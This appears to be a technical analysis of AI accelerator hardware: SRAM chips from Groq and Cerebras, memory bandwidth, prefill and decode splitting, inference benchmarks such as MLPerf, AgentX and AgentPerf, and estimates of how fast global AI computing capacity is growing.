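HBM stores each bit as a charge in a cell with a single transistor. SRAM usually needs six transistors per bit, so it takes up far more silicon, but it is faster to read. It also sits among the arithmetic units, so designers can connect the two with huge numbers of very short wires. Every accelerator has some SRAM for the data it needs next, but Groq and Cerebras use it to hold the whole model.

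The Rubin and Groq figures in the table come from 3DTested, the Trainium3 figures from NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*, and the Cerebras figures from Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public.

| | Memory | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB HBM | 22 TB/s | 13 ms |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 GB HBM | 4.9 TB/s | 29 ms |
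| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB SRAM | 150 TB/s | 0.003 ms |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB SRAM | 21,000 TB/s | 0.002 ms |

If a model's weights fill a chip's memory and are all used for every token, the last column shows the minimum time per token. A Rubin with full memory could produce at most 76 tokens per second for one user. The SRAM chips' memory would allow hundreds of thousands, so something else limits their speed.

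Cerebras correctly advertises that its chip has 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of a B200. The chip also has about 29 times as much silicon, so its bandwidth per unit of area is about 90 times the B200's.

### Groq plans every step in advance

A Groq 3 chip can store only half a gigabyte of data, so even a small model needs dozens of chips, which have to exchange results in every layer. On an ordinary network, the sending and receiving chips must first set up a link and wait for their turn. When the chips send data for only one user's token, this delay makes up most of the transfer time.

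Groq avoids most of it with a fixed schedule. Before the model runs, the compiler (the program that turns a model into chip instructions) sets what every chip will do in each clock cycle and when each piece of data will cross each link. Chips then send data without a prior request, and the receiver uses it in the cycle when it arrives. According to NVIDIA, the chips process data in 320-byte pieces, so they can send the first part of a result while still calculating the rest. The hardware also corrects for small differences between the chips' clocks.

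Nvidia's version, the Groq 3 LPX, is a rack of 256 chips with 128 gigabytes of SRAM in total, less than half the HBM on one Rubin GPU.

### Cerebras keeps the wafer whole

Cerebras makes a single processor from a whole silicon wafer instead of cutting the wafer into many processors. The processor is 58 times the size of one of the B200's two dies. It has 900,000 small cores, each with about 49 kilobytes of SRAM, and data moves between them without leaving the silicon.

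A wafer-sized chip has to tolerate defects, because no factory can make a perfect wafer. If an area the size of a B200 die had 0.8 defects on average, about 45% of such dies would be flawless, but the wafer would have around 46 defects and would almost never be flawless. Cerebras gets around this by making the cores tiny and adding spare ones. A defect usually ruins only one of the 900,000 cores, and the chip sends data around it over spare links. Cooling and powering such a large chip was also hard, and Cerebras writes that it had to learn how to package the wafer without cracking it.

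### How many chips a large model needs

Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, is a good test of memory capacity because its weights are open. Xie and colleagues report that it has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. The weights alone take up 550 gigabytes at 4 bits each, or 1,100 gigabytes at 8 bits.

| | Units needed at 4 bits | Units needed at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
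| Rubin | 2 | 4 |
| Trainium3 | 4 | 8 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 13 | 25 |
| Groq 3 | 1,100 (5 racks) | 2,200 (9 racks) |

Thirteen wafers contain as much silicon as 377 B200s. Large mixture-of-experts models like Ergo are poorly suited to SRAM because all of the weights must be in memory, although each token uses only 5% of them. Unless many users share the machine, the operator pays for enormous bandwidth to weights that are idle most of the time.

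These chips also need memory for each conversation's KV cache. The 80-layer model from the first section needs 1.34 gigabytes of cache for 4,096 tokens, so a 100,000-token conversation would take up 33 gigabytes, three quarters of the memory on a Cerebras wafer. Many newer models have much smaller caches, which helps these chips a great deal.

### Speed for one user

The fastest published results come from different models, so they do not rank the hardware:

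| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second, one user | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 (31 billion weights) | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis |
| Trainium3 with Trainium3SR | Ergo (1.1 trillion weights) | up to 2,200 | Amazon |
| Cerebras | GPT-5.6 Sol (size not public) | 750 | Cerebras |
| Trainium3 alone | Ergo (1.1 trillion weights) | 400 | Amazon |

Only the first figure was measured independently. Artificial Analysis used prompts of 100,000 tokens, and got almost the same speed with prompts of 10,000 tokens (3,382 tokens per second). Nvidia says this is four times as fast as the nearest alternative. But StorageReview points out that Nvidia's system was private and unreleased, while the competitors' results came from public services with paying customers. A service handling other users' requests at the same time would probably be slower.

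Gemma 4 takes up 62 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The rack's 256 chips could together read that in 1.6 microseconds, but each token took 291 microseconds. Most of that time must have gone to moving results between chips and to steps that have to wait for earlier ones, so these are the main limits on the machines' speed.

GPUs have the same problem, but worse. Eight B200s need about a millisecond to read Gemma 4 from memory. Without software that drafts several tokens at once, that would limit them to about 1,030 tokens per second. A rack of 72 Rubins could read it in 0.04 milliseconds, so memory would allow about 25,000 tokens per second. GPUs are far slower than that in practice, which suggests that Groq's fixed schedule matters at least as much as its SRAM.

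### Output per dollar and per watt

There seem to be no independent measurements of how much text either design generates per dollar or per watt, which is a serious gap given how much money is going into them. The makers claim large gains. NVIDIA, for example, projects that Vera Rubin racks with LPX will produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 NVL72 when running a model with 2 trillion weights at 400 tokens per second per user.

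Much of that factor comes from the speed chosen for the comparison. In SemiAnalysis's tests of DeepSeek R1 on a GB200 rack, which is a generation older than Rubin, output per GPU was almost 99% lower at 250 tokens per second per user than at 25. At 400 it would be lower still, so almost any system designed for that speed would look many times better.

Nvidia projects that Vera Rubin alone will earn up to five times as much revenue per megawatt as the GB200, and up to ten times as much with LPX. Adding LPX would therefore double the revenue. This depends on customers paying extra for speed, since Nvidia bases its projection on an assumed price list.

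According to daily.dev, fast tokens could sell for as much as $45 per million. At that price, a 5,000-token answer would cost 23 cents. It would take 7 seconds at 750 tokens per second, compared with 83 seconds at 60 tokens per second, the speed Nvidia considers typical of popular coding tools. A programmer might pay 23 cents to save more than a minute, but someone processing a million documents overnight would not.

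Cerebras's contract with OpenAI, worth more than $20 billion for 750 megawatts, implies a price of roughly $27 million per megawatt. Nvidia's GB300 racks cost $23 million to $30 million per megawatt, if they draw as much power as the GB200 version. The Cerebras price covers a service and the Nvidia price only the hardware, but the two are close enough that the comparison depends mainly on how many tokens each system produces per megawatt, a figure Cerebras has not published.

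### How the designs entered the mainstream

Nvidia made a $20 billion deal with Groq in December 2025. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired key staff, including founder Jonathan Ross, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026), a Chinese news report. Former Groq engineers have since sued the company's board, alleging that it kept billions from other shareholders. Downing (2026), in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*, adds that what remains of Groq now plans to install Nvidia's LPX racks.

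Nvidia announced LPX in March 2026 and had it in full production by August (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia Groq 3 LPX enters full production for faster agentic AI inference*). The first named site, a data centre of the cloud company Nebius, is due to go into service late in 2026, but Nvidia has not said how many racks it will hold. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said he would give Groq chips about a quarter of the space in a data centre for coding and fill the rest with Vera Rubin.

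OpenAI agreed to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing power in a deal announced in January 2026. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (2026) reports that OpenAI can expand this to 2 gigawatts. Claw Times reports a schedule of 250 megawatts a year from 2026 to 2028 and a $1 billion loan from OpenAI. Cerebras's accounts for the first half of 2026 show a new loan of that size.

Cerebras seems to have delivered only a small part of the capacity it has sold. In August, Cerebras (2026) had just over 600 megawatts of data-centre space in use or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) gives the company's cloud revenue for the third quarter as $142 million. If OpenAI's price is typical and covers three to five years of service, which is a guess at the contract's length, that revenue would correspond to roughly 65 to 105 megawatts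 in operation.

*Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Cerebras has since reached agreements with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft. But its order backlog rose only from $25 billion to $26 billion in the third quarter, and a large part of that comes from OpenAI, so the newer deals are probably small.

**Amazon** is both a customer and a competitor of Cerebras. It plans to offer Cerebras machines through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, in early 2027. On 1 December 2026 it announced Trainium3SR, which combines Trainium3 with an SRAM chip that Amazon developed. The system is in limited preview, with more capacity to follow over the next few months (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference and introduces advances across infra*). Amazon has not said how many chips the system uses or how much SRAM each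 one has, so outsiders cannot yet work out what it costs to reach 2,200 tokens per second.

### Splitting prefill and decode

All of these companies now combine SRAM chips with ordinary accelerators. In the simplest arrangement, GPUs or Trainium3 chips do the prefill, then send the KV cache to the SRAM chips for decode. AMD (2026) announced such a system in July 2026, which pairs its Helios GPU racks with Cerebras wafers.

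Nvidia had earlier planned Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill, the other half of the job. It was to use cheaper memory than HBM, as More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* explains. Daily.dev describes the LPX as effectively replacing that plan.

For very large models, Nvidia also splits decode itself. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which reads the conversation's KV cache, and a feed-forward part, which holds most of the weights but needs only the current token. *Nvidia Inference* (jianyuh, 2026) explains why attention suits GPUs with plenty of HBM and the feed-forward part suits Groq's chips. With this split, the caches take up no SRAM, but each token's data must travel from one kind of chip to the other and back in every layer. At 400 tokens per second, a token in a 60-layer model would make 120 of these trips in 2.5 milliseconds, or one every 21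 microseconds. That may be why Nvidia projects speeds of around 400 tokens per second for its largest models rather than 3,400.

In a third option, the Groq chips run a small model that predicts the next few tokens, and the large model on the GPUs then checks them all at once.

Cerebras claims that moving prefill to other chips raises throughput by up to five times. This is possible if a Cerebras machine spends 80% of its time on prefill, since without that work it could generate five times as many answers in the same time. Long prompts with short answers, which are common with coding agents, could well produce such a split.

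But the GPUs that take over the prefill cost money. The gain per dollar depends on how cheaply they do it, compared with the Cerebras machine:

| Time the machine spent on prefill | Gain in its own output | Gain per dollar, if GPUs do prefill at half the cost | Gain per dollar, at a quarter of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.11 times | 1.18 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.33 times | 1.6 times |
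| 80% | 5 times | 1.67 times | 2.5 times |

If prefill costs as much on the GPUs as on the SRAM system, splitting the work brings no gain per dollar. The claimed fivefold gain is therefore in the output of the scarce fast machine. Splitting the work very likely makes SRAM systems cheaper to run, but by less than a factor of five. No one has independently tested this. Cerebras expected the AMD system to be in production in the last quarter of 2026.

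It is also a comparison with Cerebras machines working alone. Compared with GPUs working alone, SRAM chips add output only at high speeds. NVIDIA advises customers to keep large batch jobs on Rubin GPUs, and Huang would leave three quarters of a coding data centre to those GPUs, which suggests that the Groq chips don't produce more at every speed.

### What Epoch AI's counts leave out

Epoch AI leaves smaller chip designers such as Groq and Cerebras out of its totals, but so far this makes almost no difference to the world total. Cerebras's revenue of $211 million in the third quarter of 2026 was less than 0.4% of the $57.0 billion that NVIDIA (2025) reported for a quarter a year earlier.

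The omission will matter a little more by the end of 2027. With 600 megawatts, an operator could run GB200 racks equivalent to about 860,000 H100e, which is less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone. Groq's chips would also add little, since an LPX rack's peak speed is about 160 H100e and 1,000 racks would add 160,000. Cerebras's wafers use neither HBM nor CoWoS packaging, so they add to the supply of AI chips without taking scarce parts from other chipmakers.

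Comparing memory bandwidth instead would give a very different result. About 3,300 Cerebras wafers would match the combined bandwidth of all the chips Epoch AI has counted since 2022, which is 70 million terabytes per second. If each wafer needs 30 kilowatts with its cooling, they would draw 100 megawatts, near the top of the range estimated above for what Cerebras already has in operation. But the wafers would hold only 147 terabytes of data, as much as about 1,000 H200s, so they could serve only a tiny fraction as many users as all the counted chips.

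## Measuring usable computing power

Cerebras wafers have far more memory bandwidth than GPUs but far less memory per dollar, so their ranking depends on whether bandwidth or capacity matters more. Comparisons of more conventional chips also depend on the measure used. The GPU in Nvidia's GB300 rack has 2.5 times the peak arithmetic speed of an H100, but in tests and modeling from 2026, its lead over chips from the H100's generation ranged from 15 to 80 times.

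### Peak arithmetic

Even the peak speed has several versions. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an Epoch AI study of the world's capacity to run AI models, lists a GB200 rack at 720,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, or 10,000 trillion for each of its 72 GPUs. Nvidia could compare this GPU with the H100 in at least four ways (speeds in trillions of operations per second):

| GB200 GPU | H100 | Ratio |
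|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, dense: 5,000 | 8-bit, dense: 1,979 | 2.5 |
| 4-bit, dense: 10,000 | 8-bit, dense: 1,979 | 5 |
| 4-bit, sparse: 20,000 | 8-bit, dense: 1,979 | 10 |
| 4-bit, sparse: 20,000 | 16-bit, dense: 989 | 20 |

All four use real specifications, but only the first compares like with like. Counting in H100e avoids the problem by always comparing dense 8-bit speed. However, it leaves out 4-bit speed, even when customers use it. The GB300's GPU does 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster than the GB200's, but both count as about 2.5 H100e.

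### Utilisation in training

Utilisation is the share of peak computing power that a real job achieves. In training, it is normally the number of operations the model requires divided by the number the chips could have done in the same time. A company can raise the figure by counting extra operations. For example, developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, which can add a third to the arithmetic. If the company counts the recalculation, it could report 53% for a run that uses 40% of the peak for necessary work.

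Shorter number formats can speed up a training run while lowering its utilisation. Suppose a run reaches 40% of a chip's 16-bit peak, and switching to 8 bits makes it 1.5 times as fast. The chip's 8-bit peak is twice as high, so utilisation falls to 30%.

The evidence that utilisation has improved is weak. Epoch AI found estimates for only 22 models, among which utilisation rose by a factor of 1.1 per year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2). The computing power used to train the largest models grew by a factor of about 4.2 per year. Utilisation would account for about 7% of that growth, and possibly none, so Epoch AI left it out of its analysis.

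Individual reports suggest that most of the improvement came early. Google estimated that OpenAI got about 21% of peak speed when it trained GPT-3 in 2020, and reported 46% for its own PaLM model in 2022. Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024, using 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, compared with 6,144 TPUs for PaLM. Larger clusters and shorter number formats lower utilisation, so staying near 40% may reflect better software. A gain of 1.1 times a year can't last, since it would take a company from 40% to 100% in under ten years.

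### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Utilisation is a poor measure of decode performance, because the arithmetic units are often idle while they wait for memory. Epoch AI published its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to address this problem. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that inference performance can improve much more than gains in arithmetic speed would suggest. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison.

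The index estimates how much agent work each chip can do on a fixed workload, in units of GB300s. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, so an H100 scores about 0.04. A GPU in a GB300 rack scores about 1.9 times as high as the same GPU in an eight-GPU server because the rack has a larger scale-up network. The two are equal when measured in H100e.

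The index presumably builds on the model in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, which Epoch AI had published in May. That model applies the roofline rule and assumes that the software overlaps the decode of one batch with the prefill of the next:

time per batch = the larger of (all arithmetic time) and (all data-movement time)

output speed = conversations × tokens per answer ÷ time per batch

Epoch AI applied this to Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model whose trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, a GB200 rack needs 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic per conversation. Moving the weights takes 869 milliseconds regardless of the number of conversations, and moving the caches adds 0.5 milliseconds per conversation. Memory is therefore the limit up to about 870 conversations, and arithmetic is the limit beyond that. With prompts of 25,000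 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at 130 conversations.

Real systems are slower than this. Epoch AI compared the model with 111 test runs of the similar Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia GPUs, and got the best fit by assuming 65% of peak arithmetic speed, 30% of peak memory bandwidth and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowered its estimate for the rack from about 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The 30% is low partly because it includes the time GPUs spend exchanging data, which the May model doesn't count separately.

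The same figures roughly show how such a model reranks chips. Suppose 64 chips run Kimi K2.6 for coding agents, each with a history of 142,000 tokens that takes up about 5 gigabytes of cache. At 35 tokens per second for each agent, the chips have 28.6 milliseconds per token, or 23.6 after the fixed delay. In that time, 64 H100s running at 30% of their bandwidth can read about 1,520 gigabytes. The weights take up 500 of those gigabytes, which leaves enough to read 203 caches.

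| 64 chips of each type | H100e per chip | Memory bandwidth per chip | Agents served | Relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 0.67 | 2.9 TB/s | 162 | 0.80 |
| TPU v6e | 0.93 | 1.6 TB/s | 44 | 0.22 |
| H100 | 1.00 | 3.35 TB/s | 203 | 1 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 4.8 TB/s | 334 | 1.65 |
| Trainium3 | 1.27 | 4.9 TB/s | 343 | 1.69 |

These figures show how far the order can change, though they are not scores from Epoch AI's index. TPU v6e has 38% more peak arithmetic than Trainium2 but serves about a quarter as many agents. The calculation leaves out prefill, and including it would help the chips with more arithmetic. It also uses efficiencies that Epoch AI fitted to Nvidia GPUs, and Amazon's and Google's chips may use a larger or smaller share of their bandwidth. The H100 result is probably too high because 64 H100s would be spread over eight servers with slow links between them, while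 64 TPUs fit in one pod.

The calculation also helps explain how a GB300 can be worth 25 H100s when none of its main specifications is more than about four times as high. Every group of chips has to read the model's weights before it can serve any agents, which leaves small or slow groups little time to read caches. Each GB300 has 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100. A group of 64 GB300s would serve 624 agents, 3.1 times as many as 64 H100s. A group of 24 would serve 171, about 13 times as many as the 13 agents that 24 H100s would serve.

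That sensitivity is the main weakness of any single score. A smaller model, shorter conversations or a larger group of chips would greatly narrow the gap between the GB300 and the H100. In Epoch AI's May estimates, the same Blackwell racks produce 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. The index is still a better guide than H100e to a chip's value for running agents, but it isn't meant for training, where H100e remains more suitable.

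### Benchmarks at a fixed response speed

A benchmark measures performance instead of estimating it from the model's assumptions. The best known is MLPerf, from the industry group MLCommons. Companies run the same AI models on their own systems, under common rules for accuracy and response time, and submit the results for review. The inference tests long used unrelated requests, but Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS* that MLCommons added tests with AI agents in September 2026.

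MLCommons's newer test, MLPerf Endpoints, shows how much a result depends on the number of users. NVIDIA (2026) announced in November that its Vera Rubin rack led the test in agentic inference. Nexithon Technologies gives two of the Vera Rubin results:

| Requests at once | Total tokens/s | Tokens/s per user | Wait for the first token (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 s |
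| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 s |

The larger batch produces 61 times as much text, but a tenth of the users wait more than nine seconds for an answer to begin. Few people would want to use such a service interactively, and a maker that quotes only the total output leaves out this delay.

Makers can also compare systems at the high-speed end of the range. NVIDIA says that Vera Rubin produces up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as the GB300 when each user gets 160 tokens per second, though Rubin's memory is only 2.75 times as fast. The ratio can become almost arbitrarily large at a speed the older system can barely reach, because that system's output is then close to zero. In the Endpoints test, Rubin itself delivered about 160 tokens per second per user with only five requests in progress.

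One solution is to count only the requests that meet every response-time target, a measure called goodput. Goodput can fall while total output rises, because the system accepts more requests than it can serve in time. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius used a similar approach in an eight-hour test of one server with eight B300s and 512 coding sessions. When they added fast shared storage for old KV caches, the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour, and the share of successful requests that started within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. WEKA sells such storage, so it had an incentive to pick a workload that benefits from it. But the GPUs were the same before and after, so counting chips would not have revealed the change.

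**AgentX**, SemiAnalysis's test of coding agents, replays 393 sessions that its staff ran with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* explains the method. The firm recorded the length and timing of each request and which parts of each prompt repeated earlier prompts, then replaced the text with made-up tokens. In the replay, a simulated agent sends its next request only after the requests it depends on have finished and the recorded pause for using tools has passed. After a warm-up, the testers measure the system for an hour.

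The median request has 142,016 tokens of input and 444 of output. Most of the input is earlier conversation, so a system does well if it can keep that conversation in memory. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Quilici and colleagues found that a server with eight B300s could hold the caches for 43 million tokens, and one with eight B200s could hold 22 million. The B300 server holds nearly twice as many with only 50% more memory because the weights take up about 800 gigabytes in both servers, leaving roughly 1,500 gigabytes for caches on the B300s and 740 on the B200s.

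SemiAnalysis also controls for two less obvious advantages. Many systems use a small model to draft several tokens ahead. Made-up text would be unusually easy or hard to draft, so the firm bases the drafting success rate on real coding text. It also limits how much ordinary server memory most systems can use for caches, since a company could otherwise win by adding cheap DRAM. The remaining weakness is that all 393 sessions come from one firm's staff and one coding tool.

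**AgentPerf**, from Artificial Analysis, turns the question round. It fixes the response speed and finds out how many agents a system can serve. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) sets three levels of service:

| Level | Tokens/s per agent | Longest wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 s |
| 2 | 60 | 5 s |
| 3 | 180 | 3 s |

In AgentPerf, three quarters of requests must reach the required speed, and 95% must start in time. The testers double the number of agents until the system fails, then search for the highest number that passes. They keep most of the sessions secret so that companies can't tune their systems to the test. Prompts average about 27,000 tokens, far fewer than is typical in AgentX, so AgentPerf puts less pressure on memory.

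Software affects the results of all these tests. The Decoder reports that Nvidia doubled its MLPerf throughput on the same hardware by changing only the software. Nvidia claims gains of up to five times in four months for some fast-response work on the GB200. A benchmark result may therefore be a poor guide to the same chip's performance months later. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* criticizes companies for often submitting software built specially for a benchmark. The firm continuously reruns its own tests with software that customers can use.

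### Output per dollar and per megawatt

Buyers ultimately care about how much computing they get for their money or electricity. Measuring this requires a figure for price or power use as well as speed, and the price or power figure is often less reliable than the speed figure.

Performance per dollar depends on who is paying. In the September test by Ibarra and colleagues, Google's Ironwood produced 50% more per dollar than a B200 at the price an outside buyer would pay, and 77% more at Google's own cost, which they estimate at $1.03 per chip-hour. The results differ even more for TPU v6e. By Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, it offered 5.9 times the H100's peak arithmetic per dollar of purchase price, and Trainium2 offered 4.4 times. But in Artificial Analysis's test, which used measured output and a rental list price instead of peak speed and Google's purchase price, v6e produced only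 a fifth as much per dollar as Nvidia's GPUs.

Measurements of computing per unit of power depend on which equipment the testers include. AgentPerf's main result is agents per megawatt, but Artificial Analysis counts only the power used by the accelerators and their HBM, not by processors, networks or cooling. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives the GB300's score as 61,400 agents per megawatt, or 57.5 per GPU, which implies about 940 watts per GPU. With its share of servers and network, a GB300 needs about 2.1 kilowatts, so a megawatt would support around 27,000 agents, before counting cooling. Counting only accelerators and HBM would also favour a system like Huawei's CloudMatrix, because it would leave out the power used by its thousands of optical modules.

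The GB300 has now gone through enough of these measures to show how far apart they can be:

| Measure | GB300 compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic per chip | H100 or H200 | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI's index, per chip | H100 | about 25 |
| AgentPerf, agents per chip | H200 | 41 |
| AgentPerf, agents per megawatt | H200 | 24 |
| Nvidia's AgentX figure per megawatt, DeepSeek V4 Pro | H200 | up to 15 |
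| Nvidia's AgentX figure per megawatt, Kimi K3 | H200 | up to 80 |

Memory capacity probably explains most of the spread. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro leaves about 330 gigabytes of that for caches, and in AgentPerf such a server could handle only about 11 agents. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so it needs at least two H200 servers, which have to exchange data over the slow scale-out network. The 80-fold figure therefore reflects a model outgrowing the older system. For a model that fits comfortably on both, the ratio would be much closer to 2.5.

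Nvidia supplied the GB300's settings for AgentPerf. Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and AMD's MI355X itself, and warns that both may have more room to improve.

### Which chips have entered

Most published results are for GPUs. The Decoder notes that Google's Ironwood and Cerebras's chips were missing from MLPerf Inference v6.0, and AgentPerf launched with only Nvidia and AMD chips. InferenceX, the SemiAnalysis benchmark that includes AgentX, has expanded furthest beyond GPUs. By early November 2026 it covered Ironwood and OpenAI's Jalapeño, and SemiAnalysis planned to add chips from the start-up SambaNova. Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results on 25 November, according to *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026).

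A chip's absence is poor evidence that it is slow. Ironwood skipped that MLPerf round and then did well in AgentX. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, report its first results on four models:

| Model | Ironwood's output per dollar |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, 8-bit | 1.2 to 2.7 times that of the B200, B300 and MI355X, but behind Nvidia's GPUs at 4 bits |
| Qwen3.5, 8-bit | ahead of the GB300 at 8 bits, about level with it at 4 bits |
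| Kimi K3, 4-bit weights | 1.15 to 2.5 times that of the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X, close to the GB300 |
| Muse Spark Open, 4-bit weights | competitive with Nvidia's GPUs |

Two months earlier, Ironwood had trailed the GB300 at medium response times, and better software closed most of that gap. Shan and colleagues say Nvidia then had engineers and AI agents work nights and weekends to improve its Qwen3.5 result, but that Ironwood still produced 1.64 times as much per dollar across most response speeds.

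Benchmark comparisons are also biased because companies choose whether and when to submit results, and which models to tune for. A newcomer's first results are therefore likely to be among its best. Rankings cover only the chips that took part, so "the fastest chip" in a benchmark may just be the fastest GPU. Large buyers are less affected because they can test a chip on their own models before ordering it.

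### Checking a speed claim

Five facts are usually enough to judge a claim that one chip is several times better than another. The headline figure from Amazon's November submission, that Trainium3 delivers up to 2.28 times as much as Nvidia's GB300, is a good example because most of them are public:

| What to ask | Trainium3 against GB300 |
|---|---|
| What does the figure count, and per what? | Performance per dollar, at the most favourable point |
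| Which model, number format and prompt length? | GLM-5.2/5.3 with 744 billion weights, 4-bit, long coding sessions |
| How fast is each user's response? | The ratio varies with speed, and the GB300 starts its answers sooner |
| Which complete systems and software? | A Trainium3 server and a GB300 rack, using the open software vLLM, without Vera Rubin |
| Who ran the test and set the prices? | Amazon submitted the results as a preview, and the prices are estimates of the owner's costs |

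EconoTimes reports that a Trainium3 chip costs $1.05 per hour. SemiAnalysis estimates that the older GB200 costs $2.21 per GPU-hour, and a GB300 presumably costs at least as much. At those prices, the claimed 2.28 times the output per dollar means that a Trainium3 chip produces at most about 8% more than a GB300. Trainium3 is therefore at best roughly as fast as the GB300, and its advantage comes from its lower price.

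Price is also the weakest part of the claim. Trainium3's advantage would disappear if a customer paid more than $2.39 per hour for it and paid only the owner's cost for the GB300. Cloud companies add a margin to both chips, so the comparison for a customer depends on the size of each margin.

EconoTimes also reports a lead of only 4% for Trainium3 in the benchmark, so the 2.28 ratio is clearly not typical. The benchmark's long sessions suit a chip with plenty of memory bandwidth for its price, and a service with short prompts might see a different ratio. The comparison also omits Nvidia's newest GPU, Vera Rubin. Companies that already run coding agents on AWS have good reason to try Trainium3 on their own models, but those that need the first words of an answer quickly would probably still choose the GB300.

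## How much each technology has added

The simplest way to measure the growth of AI computing power is to add up the peak speed of the chips sold. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the total sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In January, Epoch AI had put the rate at 3.3-fold. Over four years, the lower rate gives a 39-fold increase and the higher one 119-fold.

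### Why the growth rate fell from 3.3 to 2.5

The two estimates start at different dates. Epoch AI's January estimate assumed a constant growth rate from 2022 onwards. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, and has slowed since. A single rate fitted to the whole period falls between the early and later rates. The new rate is just below the old estimate's 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, but that interval doesn't account for changes in the growth rate.

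Gaps in the early data also raised the January estimate. The table behind it starts with Nvidia alone, adds Google in late 2022, and adds AMD, Amazon and Huawei only in 2024. Every addition looks like growth:

| Third quarter of | H100e sold | Growth over the year | Growth, counting only companies with data for both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | – | – |
| 2023 | 394,000 | 5.3 times | 4.6 times |
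| 2024 | 1,361,000 | 3.5 times | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 3,892,000 | 2.9 times | 2.9 times |

Epoch AI thought the effect was probably minimal because the companies added in 2024 made up less than 10% of production at the start of that year, but their share in its own table is 25%. That share may be too high, because more than half of it is Amazon's chips, and the early figures for those are mostly guesses.

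Growth had already dropped below three by 2024 when the same companies are counted in both years. Bogaart and colleagues mention some evidence that it has slowed further since, but the change isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

### GPUs and other accelerators

Epoch AI's January table also shows which chips the growth came from. The figures below are in H100e:

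| | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 | Growth | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | 832,000 | 2,373,000 | 2.9 times | 61% |
| AMD GPUs | 169,000 | 203,000 | 1.2 times | 1% |
| Google TPU | 183,000 | 796,000 | 4.4 times | 24% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 132,000 | 388,000 | 2.9 times | 10% |
| Huawei Ascend | 45,000 | 132,000 | 2.9 times | 3% |
| All chips | 1,361,000 | 3,892,000 | 2.9 times | 100% |

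The combined computing power of TPU, Trainium and Ascend chips rose from 360,000 to 1,316,000 H100e (from 26% to 34% of the total). They supplied 956,000 (38%) of the 2,531,000 H100e increase, and almost two thirds of that 956,000 came from the TPU. Groq and Cerebras are missing from the table, but they sold too little to change it.

The chip companies' own figures suggest that 38% is too high. Amazon has reported 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, while the table assumes 2.5 million. Nvidia's figures differ too. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had shipped about 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025 and 4.3 million of the previous generation, but Jensen Huang gave the numbers as 3 million and 4 million. Scaling each quarter to match these totals gives:

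| | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's January table | 26% | 34% | 38% |
| With Amazon's count of Trainium2 | 24% | 31% | 34% |
| With Nvidia's counts as well | 25% | 28% | 29% |

Accelerators other than GPUs therefore probably supplied 30 to 40% of that year's increase. Uncertainty in the TPU estimate alone could move the 2025 share by about four percentage points either way.

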